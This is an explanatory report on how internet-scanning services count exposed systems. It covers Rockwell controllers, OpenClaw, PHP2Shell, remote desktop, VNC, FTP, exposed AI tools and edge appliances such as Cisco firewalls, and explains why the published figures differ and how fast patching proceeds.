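With these measures, a reader can turn a published count into an estimate of the real number:

estimated total = systems listed × share still online × precision ÷ recall

Suppose that Shodan lists 10,000 servers with a certain flaw, and that the rates from the Delft study apply.

1. About 73% of the listed servers still answer, which leaves 7,300.
2. With a precision of 12 out of 14, about 6,257 of those really have the flaw.
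3. With a recall of 12 out of 19, those 6,257 are only 63% of all the flawed servers, so the total is about 9,907.

The corrected total is almost the same as the headline figure because the errors happen to cancel. The list wrongly includes 3,743 servers that are offline or don't have the flaw, and it omits 3,650 that do. A government could use the total to gauge the size of the problem, but a company checking the list for its own server could easily get the wrong answer.

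The result changes completely if the count comes from banners and the flaw is like most of those that Huang and colleagues tested.

| Precision | Recall | Listed servers that are online and flawed | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 63% | 6,257 | 9,907 |
| 5% | 63% | 365 | 578 |
| 5% | 10% | 365 | 3,650 |

The recall of 10% in the last row is an assumption, because the study doesn't give an overall figure for banner-based detections. The 86% precision is also uncertain, because Shodan flagged only 14 containers and one more false alarm would have cut it to 80%. For most published counts, nobody has measured precision or recall for the flaw in question, so the correction gives a range at best.

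False alarms cost an intruder less than a defender, because an intruder with an automated tool can try a flagged address and move on.

### Why counts of one product differ

Scanning services can disagree widely even when they only count a product, without trying to detect a flaw. In late July 2026, attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. US authorities warned about two families of Rockwell Automation programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Several counts of Rockwell controllers on the internet soon circulated. Cheek (2026) compared them in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, written for Flare, a company that sells exposure monitoring.

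| Source | Date | Area | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 7 April 2026 | United States | 3,891 |
| Censys | 30 July 2026 | Worldwide | 4,148 |
| Censys | 30 July 2026 | United States | 2,945 |
| Flare | July to early August 2026 | United States | 1,610 |

The largest count is about two and a half times the smallest, but it covers the whole world and the smallest covers only the United States. The fair comparison is between Censys's count of 2,945 and the count of 1,610, a ratio of about 1.8.

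Most of that gap seems to come from the fingerprint, the feature a scanner uses to recognise a product. Rockwell controllers identify themselves when a scanner contacts them in their own protocol. Censys searched its records for Rockwell in the manufacturer field. Flare searched Shodan's data for the product's name, so it missed any controller that Shodan had contacted but not labelled. Limiting the search to the usual port made almost no difference, since Flare got 1,593 results without that limit. Cheek attributes the rest of the gap to differences in what the two engines scan and how they interpret the replies.

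Counting open ports would have greatly overstated the number of exposed controllers. In the United States, 62,060 hosts answered on the controllers' usual port, but Shodan had a product label for only about 1,950 of them. Others included web servers, home routers and a webcam. Searching for only one protocol also misses some controllers. Some of Rockwell's oldest models use an earlier protocol on a different port, and a separate search for that protocol found 41 American hosts, 34 of which were missing from the main data.

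The time window affects the count nearly as much as the fingerprint does. Flare found 1,512 controllers at one point in time, after removing suspected decoys, and 2,810 over a month. Changing addresses inflated the count of DeadBolt victims, but they didn't cause this difference, because Flare tracked controllers by serial number and model and only 28 of 2,623 had appeared at more than one address. Cheek infers that many controllers drop off the internet and come back as their mobile connections fail and recover. Irregular scanning by Shodan could produce the same pattern, since even a controller that is always online would be missing from the results until Shodan scanned it. In either case, an owner who checks once and finds nothing may still have an exposed controller.

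Counting hosts can overstate the number of sites, because one water plant may have several devices online, often with neighbouring addresses and the same software. Cheek took 434 American hosts from Censys and grouped those with nearby addresses, which reduced them to 285 apparent sites. The largest group had 19 hosts. At that ratio, Censys's 2,945 hosts would be about 1,900 sites. Grouping can undercount sites when a mobile network gives neighbouring addresses to unrelated customers, and overcount them when one site uses two networks. The sample may also skew the estimate, because it came from consecutive pages of search results, where neighbouring addresses tend to appear together.

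Many of the counted hosts are mobile modems, not controllers. Of 4,131 hosts in the Censys data, 1,503 ran software from two modem makers. The modem forwards outside connections to the controller behind it, so an intruder can still reach the controller, but the owner may need to fix the modem to close the route.

Honeypots inflated the count further. Serial numbers should be unique, but 42 American hosts reported the same invented one, and all of them were on cloud or hosting networks, where a real pump controller would not be installed. Another 15 shared a second number. Removing the honeypots cut the count for one model family, ControlLogix, by more than a third. Censys had already labelled some of them as honeypots but still included them in its total.

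Cheek's best estimate, based on the Censys count, is that 1,600 to 2,100 separate American sites were reachable at any one time. Applying the same grouping to Flare's own 1,512 controllers gives about 1,000 sites, so the range understates how much the estimate depends on the choice of scanner.

Honeypots make up a much smaller share of the results for common software. An older Shodan summary lists about 4.4 million results for PHP and tags 42,895 of them, or 1%, as honeypots. In the payload group of the Delft study, Shodan tagged one of 69,369 addresses. These figures include only the decoys that Shodan recognises. Even so, a few dozen decoys can distort a count of a rare industrial controller far more than a count of web servers.

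Switching scanners between counts can also create a false trend. OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own machines, often with broad access to files and accounts. SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security, counted 135,000 exposed copies in February 2026, and Censys counted 63,070 on 31 March. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) presents this as a fall of roughly 53% and attributes it to owners closing off their machines. Some owners probably did, but a difference between the scanners could explain most of the supposed fall. The first count is only 2.1 times the second, and Censys and Flare differed by a factor of 1.8 on the same controllers in the same weeks. The Censys search also covered only four ports, and all but 65 of its results were on OpenClaw's usual one, so a copy moved to a port outside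 those four would seem to have disappeared. Showing a real decline would require two counts by the same scanner using the same search.

PHP2Shell led to another set of competing numbers in October 2026. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) describes it as a pair of PHP flaws that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-109618 & CVE-2026-109619)* (2026) put the number of internet-facing PHP services at 4.4 million on 20 October, the day before the fix. About 79% of those with a known version were on a branch that PHP's developers no longer support. Webb's *PHP Core RCE Zero Day CVE-2026-109618/109619 Critical Fix* (2026) gave about 884,000 hosts on unsupported versions.

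Modat's 79% applies only to services that reveal their version, which may explain why Webb's figure is far below 79% of 4.4 million (about 3.5 million). If a quarter of the services revealed their version, 79% of that quarter would be about 870,000, very close to Webb's figure. The comparison is uncertain because Modat counted services and Webb counted hosts, and one host can run several services.

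Neither number was a count of vulnerable systems, because PHP's developers hadn't yet announced which versions had the flaws. They later released fixes for four branches, but none for version 8.1 or older. Linux distributors sometimes repair old branches themselves, so an unsupported version number wouldn't prove that a copy was still flawed. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* sorts services by the PHP version they report and lets the reader choose whether to include those that report none. So many owners hide their versions that this choice could change the total a great deal.

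Censys had used a narrower search for an earlier PHP flaw that affected Windows machines. In March 2025 it reported 19,439 potentially vulnerable copies of PHP, counting only certain releases in branches 8.1 to 8.3 on machines it had identified as running Windows. That search left out all older branches, which made up most of the large totals for PHP2Shell.

The number often drops sharply when a scanning service can separate patched from unpatched systems. News reports collected in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* put the number of exposed Microsoft SharePoint servers, which companies use to share documents, at over 8,500 in August 2026. Just over 200 of them, or about 2%, lacked the fix for a flaw that ransomware gangs were using. The same month, Shadowserver counted more than 12,100 exposed servers running Zimbra, but the report on that count says nobody knew how many were honeypots or already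 patched. The SharePoint percentage can't be used to estimate how many Zimbra servers were unpatched, because owners had been hearing about the SharePoint flaw for weeks and attackers had only just begun to use the Zimbra flaw.

Headlines sometimes confuse an exposure count with a count of something else. In November 2026 Cyber Security News announced that more than 4,000 servers running AI hacking agents were exposed to the internet "and actively attacking". Shadowserver had found about 4,200 reachable copies of such tools but had seen attack traffic from just over 80 addresses running them. The smaller count included only addresses that had contacted Shadowserver's honeypots over two weeks, so other copies may have been attacking targets that Shadowserver couldn't see.

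## How much remote desktop and forgotten software is reachable from the internet?

Shodan listed about 1.8 million remote desktop servers in April 2026, fewer than half of the 4 million that the security company Rapid7 found in 2020. The same spring, scanning services counted more than half a million Microsoft web servers past the end of support and almost 6 million machines offering FTP, a file transfer protocol from 1971. Most of the remote desktop servers are on the networks of internet providers and hosting companies, so an outsider usually can't tell who is responsible for them.

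### Remote desktop since 2017

Rapid7 ran its own scans for several years, so its counts are easy to compare with each other. According to SecurityWeek's *Millions of Endpoints Exposed via RDP*, the company found 11 million addresses with port 3389 open in 2017, but only 4.1 million of them answered as remote desktop. Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) counted 3,979,356 remote desktop servers that year, almost 5% fewer than in 2019. The 2026 figure comes from Forescout, which searched Shodan.

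| Year | Scanner | Remote desktop servers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Rapid7 | 4.1 million |
| 2019 | Rapid7 | about 4.2 million (calculated from the 5% fall) |
| 2020 | Rapid7 | 3.98 million |
| 2026 | Shodan | 1.8 million |

Rapid7's numbers barely changed in three years. The large drop coincides with the change of scanner, so part of it may not be real. Durumeric and colleagues estimated the rates of stale and missing entries in Shodan. Applying those rates to the 1.8 million gives about 1.5 million live servers if port 3389 is among the ten busiest ports, and about 3.1 million if it is among the next ninety. The number has therefore probably fallen since 2020, by between a quarter and three-fifths. But the rates are averages over many kinds of service, and nobody has published them for remote desktop alone.

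Sophos' *RDP Exposed* (2019) reports close to five million Shodan results for devices with port 3389 open, and fewer for the words "remote desktop". Sophos thought the larger number probably included firewalls that had the port open but ran no remote desktop server. This older figure counts open ports, so it isn't directly comparable with Forescout's count of 1.8 million servers.

Forescout also counted servers running Virtual Network Computing (VNC), a family of programs that serves the same purpose as remote desktop and works on most operating systems.

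| | Remote desktop | VNC |
|---|---|---|
| Servers listed by Shodan | 1.8 million | 1.6 million |
| Share in China | 22% | 70% |
| Share in the United States | 20% | 7% |
| Share in Germany | 8% | 2% |

Rapid7 found fewer than 400,000 VNC servers worldwide in 2020, and the number appears to have quadrupled since then, while remote desktop shrank. Most of the apparent growth is probably in China, because Shodan now lists only about 480,000 VNC servers elsewhere.

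Nearly 60,000 of the VNC servers, or about 4%, require no login. More than 670 of those display the control panel of an industrial system. Anyone who connects to one of these can operate what is on the screen without exploiting a software flaw.

Published figures on network type are rougher. Rapid7 found about a quarter of remote desktop servers, or one million, in the cloud networks it tracked. People who rent a Windows machine in a data centre usually control it through remote desktop. An older study, Censys' *Cloud Misconfiguration Research Report*, found more than 1.9 million remote desktop servers at a dozen cloud providers, where they made up only 2.2% of all services. The two companies may have covered different providers, which would explain some of the difference between their counts.

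### What a scanner can see of a remote desktop server

Shadowserver's *Accessible RDP Report* (2022), a tutorial for network owners, describes how the scan works. Shadowserver sends an opening request to port 3389 on each address. If the reply shows that remote desktop is running, Shadowserver then fetches the server's encryption certificate. In 2022 it also checked each server for the BlueKeep vulnerability and reported the result in a separate column.

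The certificate often contains the computer's name. At Pellam Tiles the name might be ACCOUNTS01, which would show a stranger what the server is for but not which company owns it.

The server's reply shows whether users must log in before a session opens, a requirement Microsoft calls network level authentication. Rapid7 found it on 92% of servers in 2020. A server without it shows its login screen to anyone who connects. Forescout found servers on Shodan whose login screens displayed ransom notes left by intruders.

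A scanner can often identify the Windows version too. Rapid7 identified it on only 1.1% of servers in 2020, but Forescout's breakdown covers about 1.6 million of the 1.8 million servers. Windows sends its build number in the opening messages of a network level login, before anyone enters a password, and Shodan probably reads it there.

Forescout reports that 18% of these servers run Windows versions that Microsoft no longer supports. Another 42% run Windows 10, which left normal support in October 2025, although owners can pay for further updates. The 42% is probably too high. Windows Server 2016 and 2019 share build numbers with releases of Windows 10 and have no row in Forescout's table, so the Windows 10 row likely includes some machines running these server versions, which Microsoft still supported at the time.

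None of this shows how hard it would be to log in. A scanner that doesn't try passwords can't tell whether they are weak. It usually can't see whether the server asks for a second factor, such as a code from a phone, because the server tends to ask only after a correct password. It also can't tell whether the server locks an account after several wrong guesses, because it doesn't make any.

According to the tutorial, false positives "are not really possible with this scan". That is fair if the scan only needs to show that something answers as remote desktop, although a honeypot would answer the same way.

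### Age, neglect and forgetting

A forgotten service, such as Pellam's test machine, still answers although nobody responsible for it remembers it exists. A scan can show that software is old, and repeated scans can show that nobody has updated it for years. Whether anyone remembers the service can only be inferred from these signs, often wrongly. A hospital might knowingly keep a server from 2012 because its appointment system won't run on anything newer. From outside, that server would look the same as a forgotten one.

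The clearest count of old software is for IIS, the web server built into Windows. On 23 March 2026, Shadowserver's *Over 511 000 End-of-Life Microsoft IIS instances seen in our daily scans* (2026) reported more than 511,000 copies past the end of normal support. China and the United States had the most. For over 227,000 of the copies, or 44%, Microsoft had also stopped selling extended security updates.

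The other 284,000 could still have been receiving paid updates, but a version number doesn't show whether the owner had paid. Most of them probably ran Windows Server 2012, whose paid updates Microsoft had scheduled to end in October 2026. Unless their owners have since replaced them, nearly all of the 511,000 would now be unable to get official updates.

FTP is older than any of these servers, but a machine offering it may run current software. Censys' *FTP Exposure Brief* (2026) counted 5.95 million machines offering FTP in April 2026, down about 40% from over 10.1 million two years earlier. The total number of hosts that Censys saw fell by 16% over the same period. If FTP had declined at the same rate, about 8.4 million machines would still offer it, so owners seem to have switched off or replaced many of these FTP services. Censys suggests that newer file transfer methods and cloud storage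 took their place.

Hosting companies and broadband providers appear to have included much of the remaining FTP by default. Six companies' networks hold about 1.2 million of the machines, a fifth of the total, and China Unicom's holds the most. The most common FTP program, found on about a third of services, comes with a popular control panel for web hosting. On one unusual port, Censys found around 57,000 FTP services, all belonging to one Japanese hosting company. A customer of such a company may never have chosen FTP or known that it was on.

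Some servers' settings also suggest that nobody has checked them since installation. More than 150,000 servers running Microsoft's FTP software can't encrypt connections because they have no certificate. The default settings seem to require encryption, but a new installation has no certificate and accepts unencrypted passwords. An administrator who checked only the main setting could easily believe the server was secure, so some of these machines may be maintained, but not carefully enough.

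Tracking the same software for years gives better evidence that it has been forgotten. Censys tracked four business products from January 2024 to May 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). For each product, the oldest group of versions changed its share of the total by about one percentage point or less. Censys regards these copies as probably abandoned. The simpler explanation for the steady share is that the same machines stayed online and nobody updated them. The share alone doesn't prove this, because some old copies could have disappeared while owners set up others from old installation files.

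Update rates for one of the four, a file transfer product called Cleo MFT, give a rough way to tell neglected servers from forgotten ones. In a typical month, only 1.9% of its hosts moved to a newer version. Then US authorities added two critical Cleo flaws to their list of flaws under attack, and a ransomware gang claimed to have used them. By January 2025, 63% of the hosts that Censys continued to see had moved to a newer version. Most of the owners evidently knew about their servers and could update them when they had a strong enough reason. The servers that still weren't updated are much more likely to have been forgotten, though some of their owners may have protected them in another way.

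Actively maintained software can also run on old components. Censys found that over 20% of the WordPress sites that showed both their WordPress and PHP versions in June 2026 used PHP 7.4, which lost support in November 2022. Site owners on public forums said they put off PHP upgrades because moving a site is inconvenient, so an old PHP version doesn't necessarily mean that a site has been forgotten. An abandoned site may also show a recent WordPress version, because WordPress can update itself.

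### Newly exposed AI tools

New software can appear on the internet in large numbers within weeks. Censys found AI-related tools on 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and on 267,915 in July 2026, an increase of 63%. These figures, which Pogorelec takes from Censys's annual *State of the Internet* report, cover 44 products. The most common, found on 113,926 hosts, is n8n, which people use to connect AI agents to other services.

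Of the n8n servers that report a version, 76.1% run a release affected by at least one flaw rated 9 or higher on a ten-point severity scale. This figure relies on banner-based detection, which can produce false alarms. A successful attack could be unusually rewarding because n8n stores the passwords and keys for the services it connects.

The first OpenClaw release with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April. If Censys counts OpenClaw among the 44 products and the number of exposed panels held steady until July, OpenClaw would account for about four-fifths of the growth in exposed AI tools.

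The April figure casts further doubt on the claim that OpenClaw exposure halved in early 2026, which relied on Censys's count of 63,070 a week earlier. A broader search in April is a more likely explanation for the difference than exposure growing by a third in seven days.

The total for all AI tools also depends on definitions. Censys (2026) published a preview in July that gave about 183,000 addresses for October and over 294,000 nine months later, roughly a tenth more than the final report. Both versions show growth of just over 60%, so the growth rate is more reliable than the totals. In the preview, two of the riskier products grew especially fast. Langflow, a tool for building agents, rose by 169%, and LiteLLM, which holds customers' keys to several companies' AI models, rose by 97%.

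Programs that run AI hacking agents are a much smaller group. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) announced daily scans for 15 of them in November. The number of exposed copies rose from just under 3,700 on 22 November to about 4,200 on 23 November, according to a news report listed by Shadowserver. Some of that increase may come from the new scan finding copies that were already online.

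### Working out whose machine it is

To warn the owner of an exposed machine, or to list everything one company exposes, someone has to work out who each address belongs to. They usually do it as follows.

1. **Look up the address.** Public registers show which organisation holds each block of addresses. That is enough for Pellam's three office addresses but not for the test machine.
2. **Read the certificate.** A website's certificate lists the names it serves, so one for orders-test.pellam.example would link the test machine to Pellam. A remote desktop certificate may give only the computer's name.
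3. **Check domain names.** Public records show which names point to an address, and sometimes which name the network operator has given it. A name ending in pellam.example would be a strong clue.
4. **Compare the clues.** The page title, the company logo and the other services on the machine may support one owner or suggest a different one.

A case from August 2026 shows why an investigator needs more than the register. The security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) noticed that an address on a hosting company's network had sent 455 probes looking for remote desktop. Censys had recorded a machine name at that address in a German firm's domain, and the machine appeared to be a server that manages the firm's user accounts. The researcher concluded that intruders had taken over the firm's server and were using it to search for more targets. An investigator using only the register would have contacted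 the hosting company. The name is good evidence that the server belongs to the firm, but not proof, because whoever sets up a Windows machine can give it any name.

Thousands of machines that look unrelated can also share a name. Censys' *Hiding in Plain Sight* found 2,531 remote desktop servers with the same automatically generated Windows name, because somebody had repeatedly copied one installed system. Of these, 2,162 also handled network connections identically. Some of the machines held tools for controlling infected computers or guessing passwords, and Censys thinks attackers probably control the original copy. This means that some exposed remote desktop servers belong to attackers, not to potential victims. The shared name suggests a common origin, but it doesn't identify the person renting the machines.

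Failure to identify who owns an exposed host is most serious for industrial equipment. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counted about 134,000 exposed hosts running industrial control services in early 2026, up from 129,000 in 2024. About 70% of these hosts are on consumer and mobile networks. The United States has over 40,000, roughly as many as all of Europe, and Turkey, the country with the next most, has fewer than 10,000.

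A pump house without a wired connection, for example, may use a mobile modem. The register then lists the phone company, which doesn't run the pump and can't change its settings. Verizon's mobile network alone has 10% of the exposed industrial hosts and 27.5% of the exposed screens that operators use to run equipment. The phone company presumably knows who pays for each connection and could pass on a warning, but a researcher can't be sure it will. The operator may not know the modem exists. US authorities warned in July 2026 that suppliers and installers sometimes add modems that don't appear in any inventory or routine scan.

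An intruder willing to attack any pump doesn't need to know who owns it. The intruder may not need to understand industrial protocols either, because more than 80% of the industrial hosts also run an ordinary service, such as a web page or SSH. Knowing the owner matters much more to an intruder targeting a particular company, who has to find that company's machines among everyone else's.

The reported growth in industrial exposure is less certain than the total. Censys originally counted 138,000 hosts for early 2026 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), but lowered the figure in August after deciding that some weren't real industrial devices. The 2024 total stayed at 129,000, so the increase shrank from about 9,000 hosts to 5,000. The true change could be different again if the older data contain more or fewer false devices than Censys has removed.

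### How much of the exposure belongs to companies

Forescout could link only 5% of the exposed remote desktop servers and less than 2% of the VNC servers to an industry, largely because of its method. It looked up each server's autonomous system, a group of addresses that one operator manages as a single network, in a Stanford dataset that classifies these networks by industry. It left out networks belonging to internet providers and hosting companies, partly because they contain many honeypots.

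This method works for a university or large retailer with its own autonomous system. It would miss Pellam's remote desktop server, even though the address is registered to Pellam, because a company of eighty people normally connects through its provider's network. It would also miss every company server in a rented data centre. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Internet-Facing VNC Servers Expose ICS/OT* describes the excluded majority as "honeypots, ISPs, and hosting providers", but ISPs and hosting providers own the networks, and the servers on them may belong to their customers.

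| Exposed systems | Total | Part linked to a business or industry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote desktop | 1.8 million | 91,000 | 5% |
| VNC | 1.6 million | 29,000 | 2% |
| Industrial control | 134,000 | about 33,500 | 25% |

The industrial share comes from Cybersecurity Dive's reading of a Censys chart and covers all hosts on business networks. It too leaves out companies that use mobile connections, as many utilities do.

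On the available evidence, about 5% of exposed remote desktop servers sit on the network of an identifiable organisation, but the Windows versions they run suggest that organisations own far more. At least 35% of those in Forescout's breakdown run a server edition, which few people install at home. Not all of that 35% can be attributed to organisations, because anyone who rents a cheap Windows machine in a data centre, including a criminal, usually gets a server edition too. The share owned by organisations of any size is probably several times higher than 5%, but nobody has measured it. The counts of FTP, old IIS servers and AI tools have no comparable breakdown, so the share of those that belongs to organisations is unknown.

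Remote desktop exposure looks much more common when organisations are counted instead of machines. SiliconANGLE's *Remote Desktop Protocol exposures leave 85% of organizations vulnerable to attack* (2023) reports a study by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that 85% of organisations had remote desktop reachable from the internet for at least a quarter of the month. A large organisation with thousands of addresses needs only one such server to be included.

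The 85% figure can't apply to businesses in general. A fifth of the 1.8 million servers Shodan found, about 360,000, are in the United States. The country has around six million firms with employees, so even if every server belonged to a different firm, only 6% of firms would have one. Shodan misses some servers, and exposure may have fallen since 2023, but neither comes close to explaining the difference between 6% and 85%. Unit 42's organisations must have been much larger or more exposed than the average firm. The study is still the best available evidence that companies of that kind often have at least one reachable remote desktop server.

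## How many VPN and edge appliances are exposed, and how fast are they patched?

Published counts from 2025 and 2026 add up to about 200,000 internet-facing VPN gateways, firewalls, routers and other edge appliances from seven makers, and the real number is probably much higher. Owners are often slow to patch them. After Cisco disclosed two serious flaws in its firewalls in September 2025, the number of vulnerable firewalls fell by only about 40% in seven weeks. An intruder may remain in an appliance after it is patched, and a scan from outside rarely reveals this.

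### Why edge appliances differ from other exposed systems

Pellam Tiles could take its remote desktop server off the internet and have the accountant connect through the VPN first. It can't take the VPN gateway off the internet, because staff at home need to reach it, and a stranger can usually reach it too.

The gateway is also more useful to an intruder than most exposed machines, because it checks passwords, often against the company's central list of staff accounts, and passes traffic into the office network. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives much the same reasons for attackers' interest in edge devices, in a statement quoted by SANS, a security training organisation.

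An intruder on an appliance is hard to notice. The maker controls the operating system, so the owner usually can't install the monitoring software that office computers run. Unit 42's *September 2025 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Affecting Cisco Software* describes a hacked edge device as a direct and often stealthy way into a network. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, a competitor of Cisco, but it reports that Cisco itself saw the attackers stop Cisco firewalls from logging their activity.

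Attackers can exploit the worst flaws without logging in. According to New Zealand's NCSC, in *FIRESTARTER Malware affecting Cisco ASA and FTD*, one of the two Cisco flaws let an outsider reach pages that should have required a login, and the other let an attacker run code on the firewall. An attacker who combined them gained a foothold at the edge of the network without a password. Other flaws are less useful for breaking in. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Cisco Secure Firewall ASA and FTD* warns that attackers are already using a 2026 flaw in the same firewalls, but that flaw makes the device restart.

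Some of the exposure is avoidable. A VPN login page generally has to be public, but the console where an administrator changes settings doesn't. Inside IT's *Tausende Schweizer Fortigate-Firewalls online erreichbar* (October 2026) reported that anyone on the internet could reach the consoles of 4,313 Fortinet firewalls in Switzerland.

Appliance owners sometimes have to wait for a patch. Appliances include open-source programs such as PHP and OpenSSH, and after those programs' developers fix a flaw, each appliance maker has to build and publish a new release. ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall’s Worst Bugs Aren’t Even Its Vendor’s Code* (2026) summarises a review by the security company Eclypsium of 373 security notices that 23 makers published between 15 October and 19 November 2026. Of these, 38 fixed flaws on CISA's list of flaws under attack, and 33 of the 38 concerned flaws in bundled programs,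 including the PHP2Shell flaws. A slow decline in the number of vulnerable appliances can therefore reflect delays by the maker as well as the owner.

### Exposed, vulnerable or compromised

Piotr Kijewski, who runs Shadowserver, described how its scans progress in a talk to network operators. In *Collaborative Response to Emerging Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Exposed Assets*, Kijewski (2025) lists four steps, each harder than the one before:

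1. Find the exposed device.
2. Work out which software version it runs.
3. Judge whether that version is vulnerable.
4. Look for signs that somebody has broken in.

Appliance makers often hide version numbers, so Shadowserver may have to infer them, for example by comparing the date of a file on the appliance with the date of the patch. Shadowserver avoids requests that would change anything on the device. The fourth step works only if the intruder has left something an outsider can see.

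A scanning service may be able to count exposed devices days before it can tell which are vulnerable. On 8 November 2024, Shadowserver heard that the administrator consoles of Palo Alto Networks firewalls might have an unknown flaw. Two days later it sent owners a list of exposed consoles. It could not tell which were vulnerable until 19 November, 11 days after the first warning, when somebody published working attack code and Shadowserver's honeypots recorded the first attempted attacks. On 20 November a partner passed on traces the attackers had left, and Shadowserver began to scan for them.

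Most published numbers cover only one of these stages. Shadowserver made every count in the table except one, which comes from Criminal IP's *Cisco ASA Zero-Day*. Where the table lists the method as a fingerprint, the scanner didn't check for a flaw.

| Date | Product | Exposed | Judged vulnerable | Found compromised | Counter and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Ivanti VPN gateways | – | 2,048 | – | Shadowserver, banner-based |
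| January 2025 | Fortinet firewalls | – | about 50,000 | – | Shadowserver, remote check devised by the security company watchTowr |
| September 2025 | Cisco firewalls, FTD only | about 90,000 | – | – | Criminal IP, product search |
| September 2025 | Cisco firewalls, ASA and FTD | – | nearly 50,000 | – | Shadowserver, banner-based |
| November 2025 | Cisco firewalls, ASA and FTD | – | over 30,000 | – | Shadowserver, banner-based |
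| November 2025 | Cisco IOS XE routers and switches | – | – | about 15,000 | Shadowserver, scan for the intruder's program |
| 31 March 2026 | F5 BIG-IP APM | over 17,100 | – | – | Shadowserver, fingerprint |
| 6 April 2026 | F5 BIG-IP APM | over 14,100 | – | – | Shadowserver, fingerprint |
| April 2026 | FortiClient EMS | about 2,000 | – | – | Shadowserver, fingerprint |
| May 2026 | Palo Alto VM-Series firewalls | over 5,400 | – | – | Shadowserver, fingerprint |
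| May 2026 | Ivanti EPMM | over 800 | – | – | Shadowserver, fingerprint |
| June 2026 | Ivanti Sentry | – | 19 | at least 2 | Shadowserver, vulnerability scan and a tip from the Saudi authorities |
| September 2026 | Citrix NetScaler | over 23,000 | – | – | Shadowserver, fingerprint |
| October 2026 | SonicWall SMA1000 | over 400 | – | – | Shadowserver, fingerprint |

FTD and ASA are the two kinds of software that Cisco's firewalls run. FortiClient EMS and Ivanti EPMM are servers that manage staff laptops and phones. They aren't strictly edge appliances, but they are often exposed to the internet for similar reasons.

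The total of about 200,000 is the sum of one count for each appliance in the table, excluding those two management servers. It is a rough figure because the counts span almost two years, and nearly half of it comes from Criminal IP, whose list may include firewalls that have since gone offline. But it also omits many appliances, because the Fortinet count covers only firewalls that were unpatched against one flaw, the Palo Alto count covers only firewalls that run as software on ordinary servers, and makers such as Check Point are not included.

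The counts of 50,000 vulnerable Cisco firewalls and 90,000 exposed ones cover different products and come from different scanners. Dividing the first by the second would therefore give a poor estimate of the share that were vulnerable.

The F5 count became news because F5 had just reassessed an old flaw in BIG-IP APM, which controls remote access to a company's systems. F5 had originally said the flaw could only crash BIG-IP APM, but in March 2026 it acknowledged that an attacker could use the flaw to take control. Shadowserver began listing every BIG-IP APM it could find and called the result "just a population assessment". It gave a similar warning about FortiClient EMS. A Security Affairs headline nevertheless mentioned the attacks and the 14,000 exposed systems together, and a reader could easily have concluded that all 14,000 were vulnerable.

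The May count of 5,400 Palo Alto firewalls calls for the same caution. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in a login portal, and a firewall can be included in that count without exposing the portal to the internet.

Ivanti Sentry, which controls access from staff phones to company systems, has by far the smallest count of vulnerable devices. But many Sentry appliances block scanners by default, and Shadowserver thinks the true number is higher. Attackers had installed backdoors on at least two Sentry appliances less than 48 hours after the patch came out.

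Shadowserver's *Vulnerable HTTP Report* labels unpatched Palo Alto VPN gateways "possible" for one 2024 flaw, because the scan can't detect whether the owner has applied a workaround. The report drops "possible" when the scan also finds traces of an attack, but warns that even those devices may not be compromised.

### How quickly the Cisco count fell

In May 2025, several government incident-response agencies asked Cisco to help investigate attacks on its firewalls (Cisco, 2025). Cisco disclosed the flaws on 25 September and published fixed software. CISA gave federal agencies 24 hours to secure their firewalls. Shadowserver began checking for the flaws on 29 September, so its scans don't show how many owners patched in the first four days.

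Cybersecurity Dive reported that first count as nearly 50,000. A news report reposted by the blog Mesazona (2025) gives more than 45,000 for early October and over 30,000 for mid-November, about 49 days after disclosure. The table below starts from the first count and uses estimates for days without a count.

| Days after disclosure | Vulnerable firewalls | Share of first count | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
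| 4 | 50,000 | 100% | Count |
| 7 | 45,000 | 90% | Count, date approximate |
| 30 | about 36,500 | about 73% | Estimated from the counts on either side |
| 49 | 30,000 | 60% | Count |
| 90 | 15,000 to 30,000 | 30% to 60% | Projected |

The projection for day 90 is a wide range because the number of vulnerable firewalls could have followed several paths after mid-November. The higher figure applies if the number stopped falling then, and the lower one if it kept falling by about 360 a day, as it had since early October. If it instead kept falling by the same percentage each week, about 20,000 firewalls, or 40%, would still have been vulnerable at day 90.

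The decline had already slowed before then. The count fell by about 5,000 firewalls in the days between the first two figures, then took six weeks to fall by another 15,000. This slowdown is consistent with the most attentive owners patching first. It doesn't show that the count had levelled off, and the early rate is uncertain because the published figures are rounded.

The number of vulnerable firewalls fell faster in Germany than in the United States. At the end of September, Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 19,000 in the United States, and heise online's *Ongoing attacks* reported just over 2,300 in Germany. By early November, there were more than 13,500 in the United States and more than 1,000 in Germany, according to heise online's *Cisco*. The American count was still about 70% of its September level, while the German count was a little under half.

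Shadowserver's warnings don't seem to explain the difference. Its free daily reports covered 76% of North American networks and 69% of European ones in September 2025, according to Kijewski. Coverage may matter more in Asia, where it was 30%. Asia had 20,687 of the roughly 50,000 unpatched Fortinet firewalls in January 2025, more than any other continent, but that may be because it has more Fortinet firewalls.

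Owners can also wrongly believe they have patched. In November 2025 CISA found that some federal agencies had marked their Cisco firewalls as "patched" after installing a version that was still vulnerable, SecurityWeek reported. An outside check could have caught this mistake on any internet-facing firewall that revealed its version number. Banner-based detection has a poor record for other software, but here it might have been more reliable than the owner's inventory.

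A few vulnerable appliances can stay online for years. On 30 December 2025, Shadowserver added a check for a 2020 Fortinet flaw that lets some users log in to the VPN without their second factor. Fortinet had just warned that attackers were still exploiting it.

### Other reasons for a falling count

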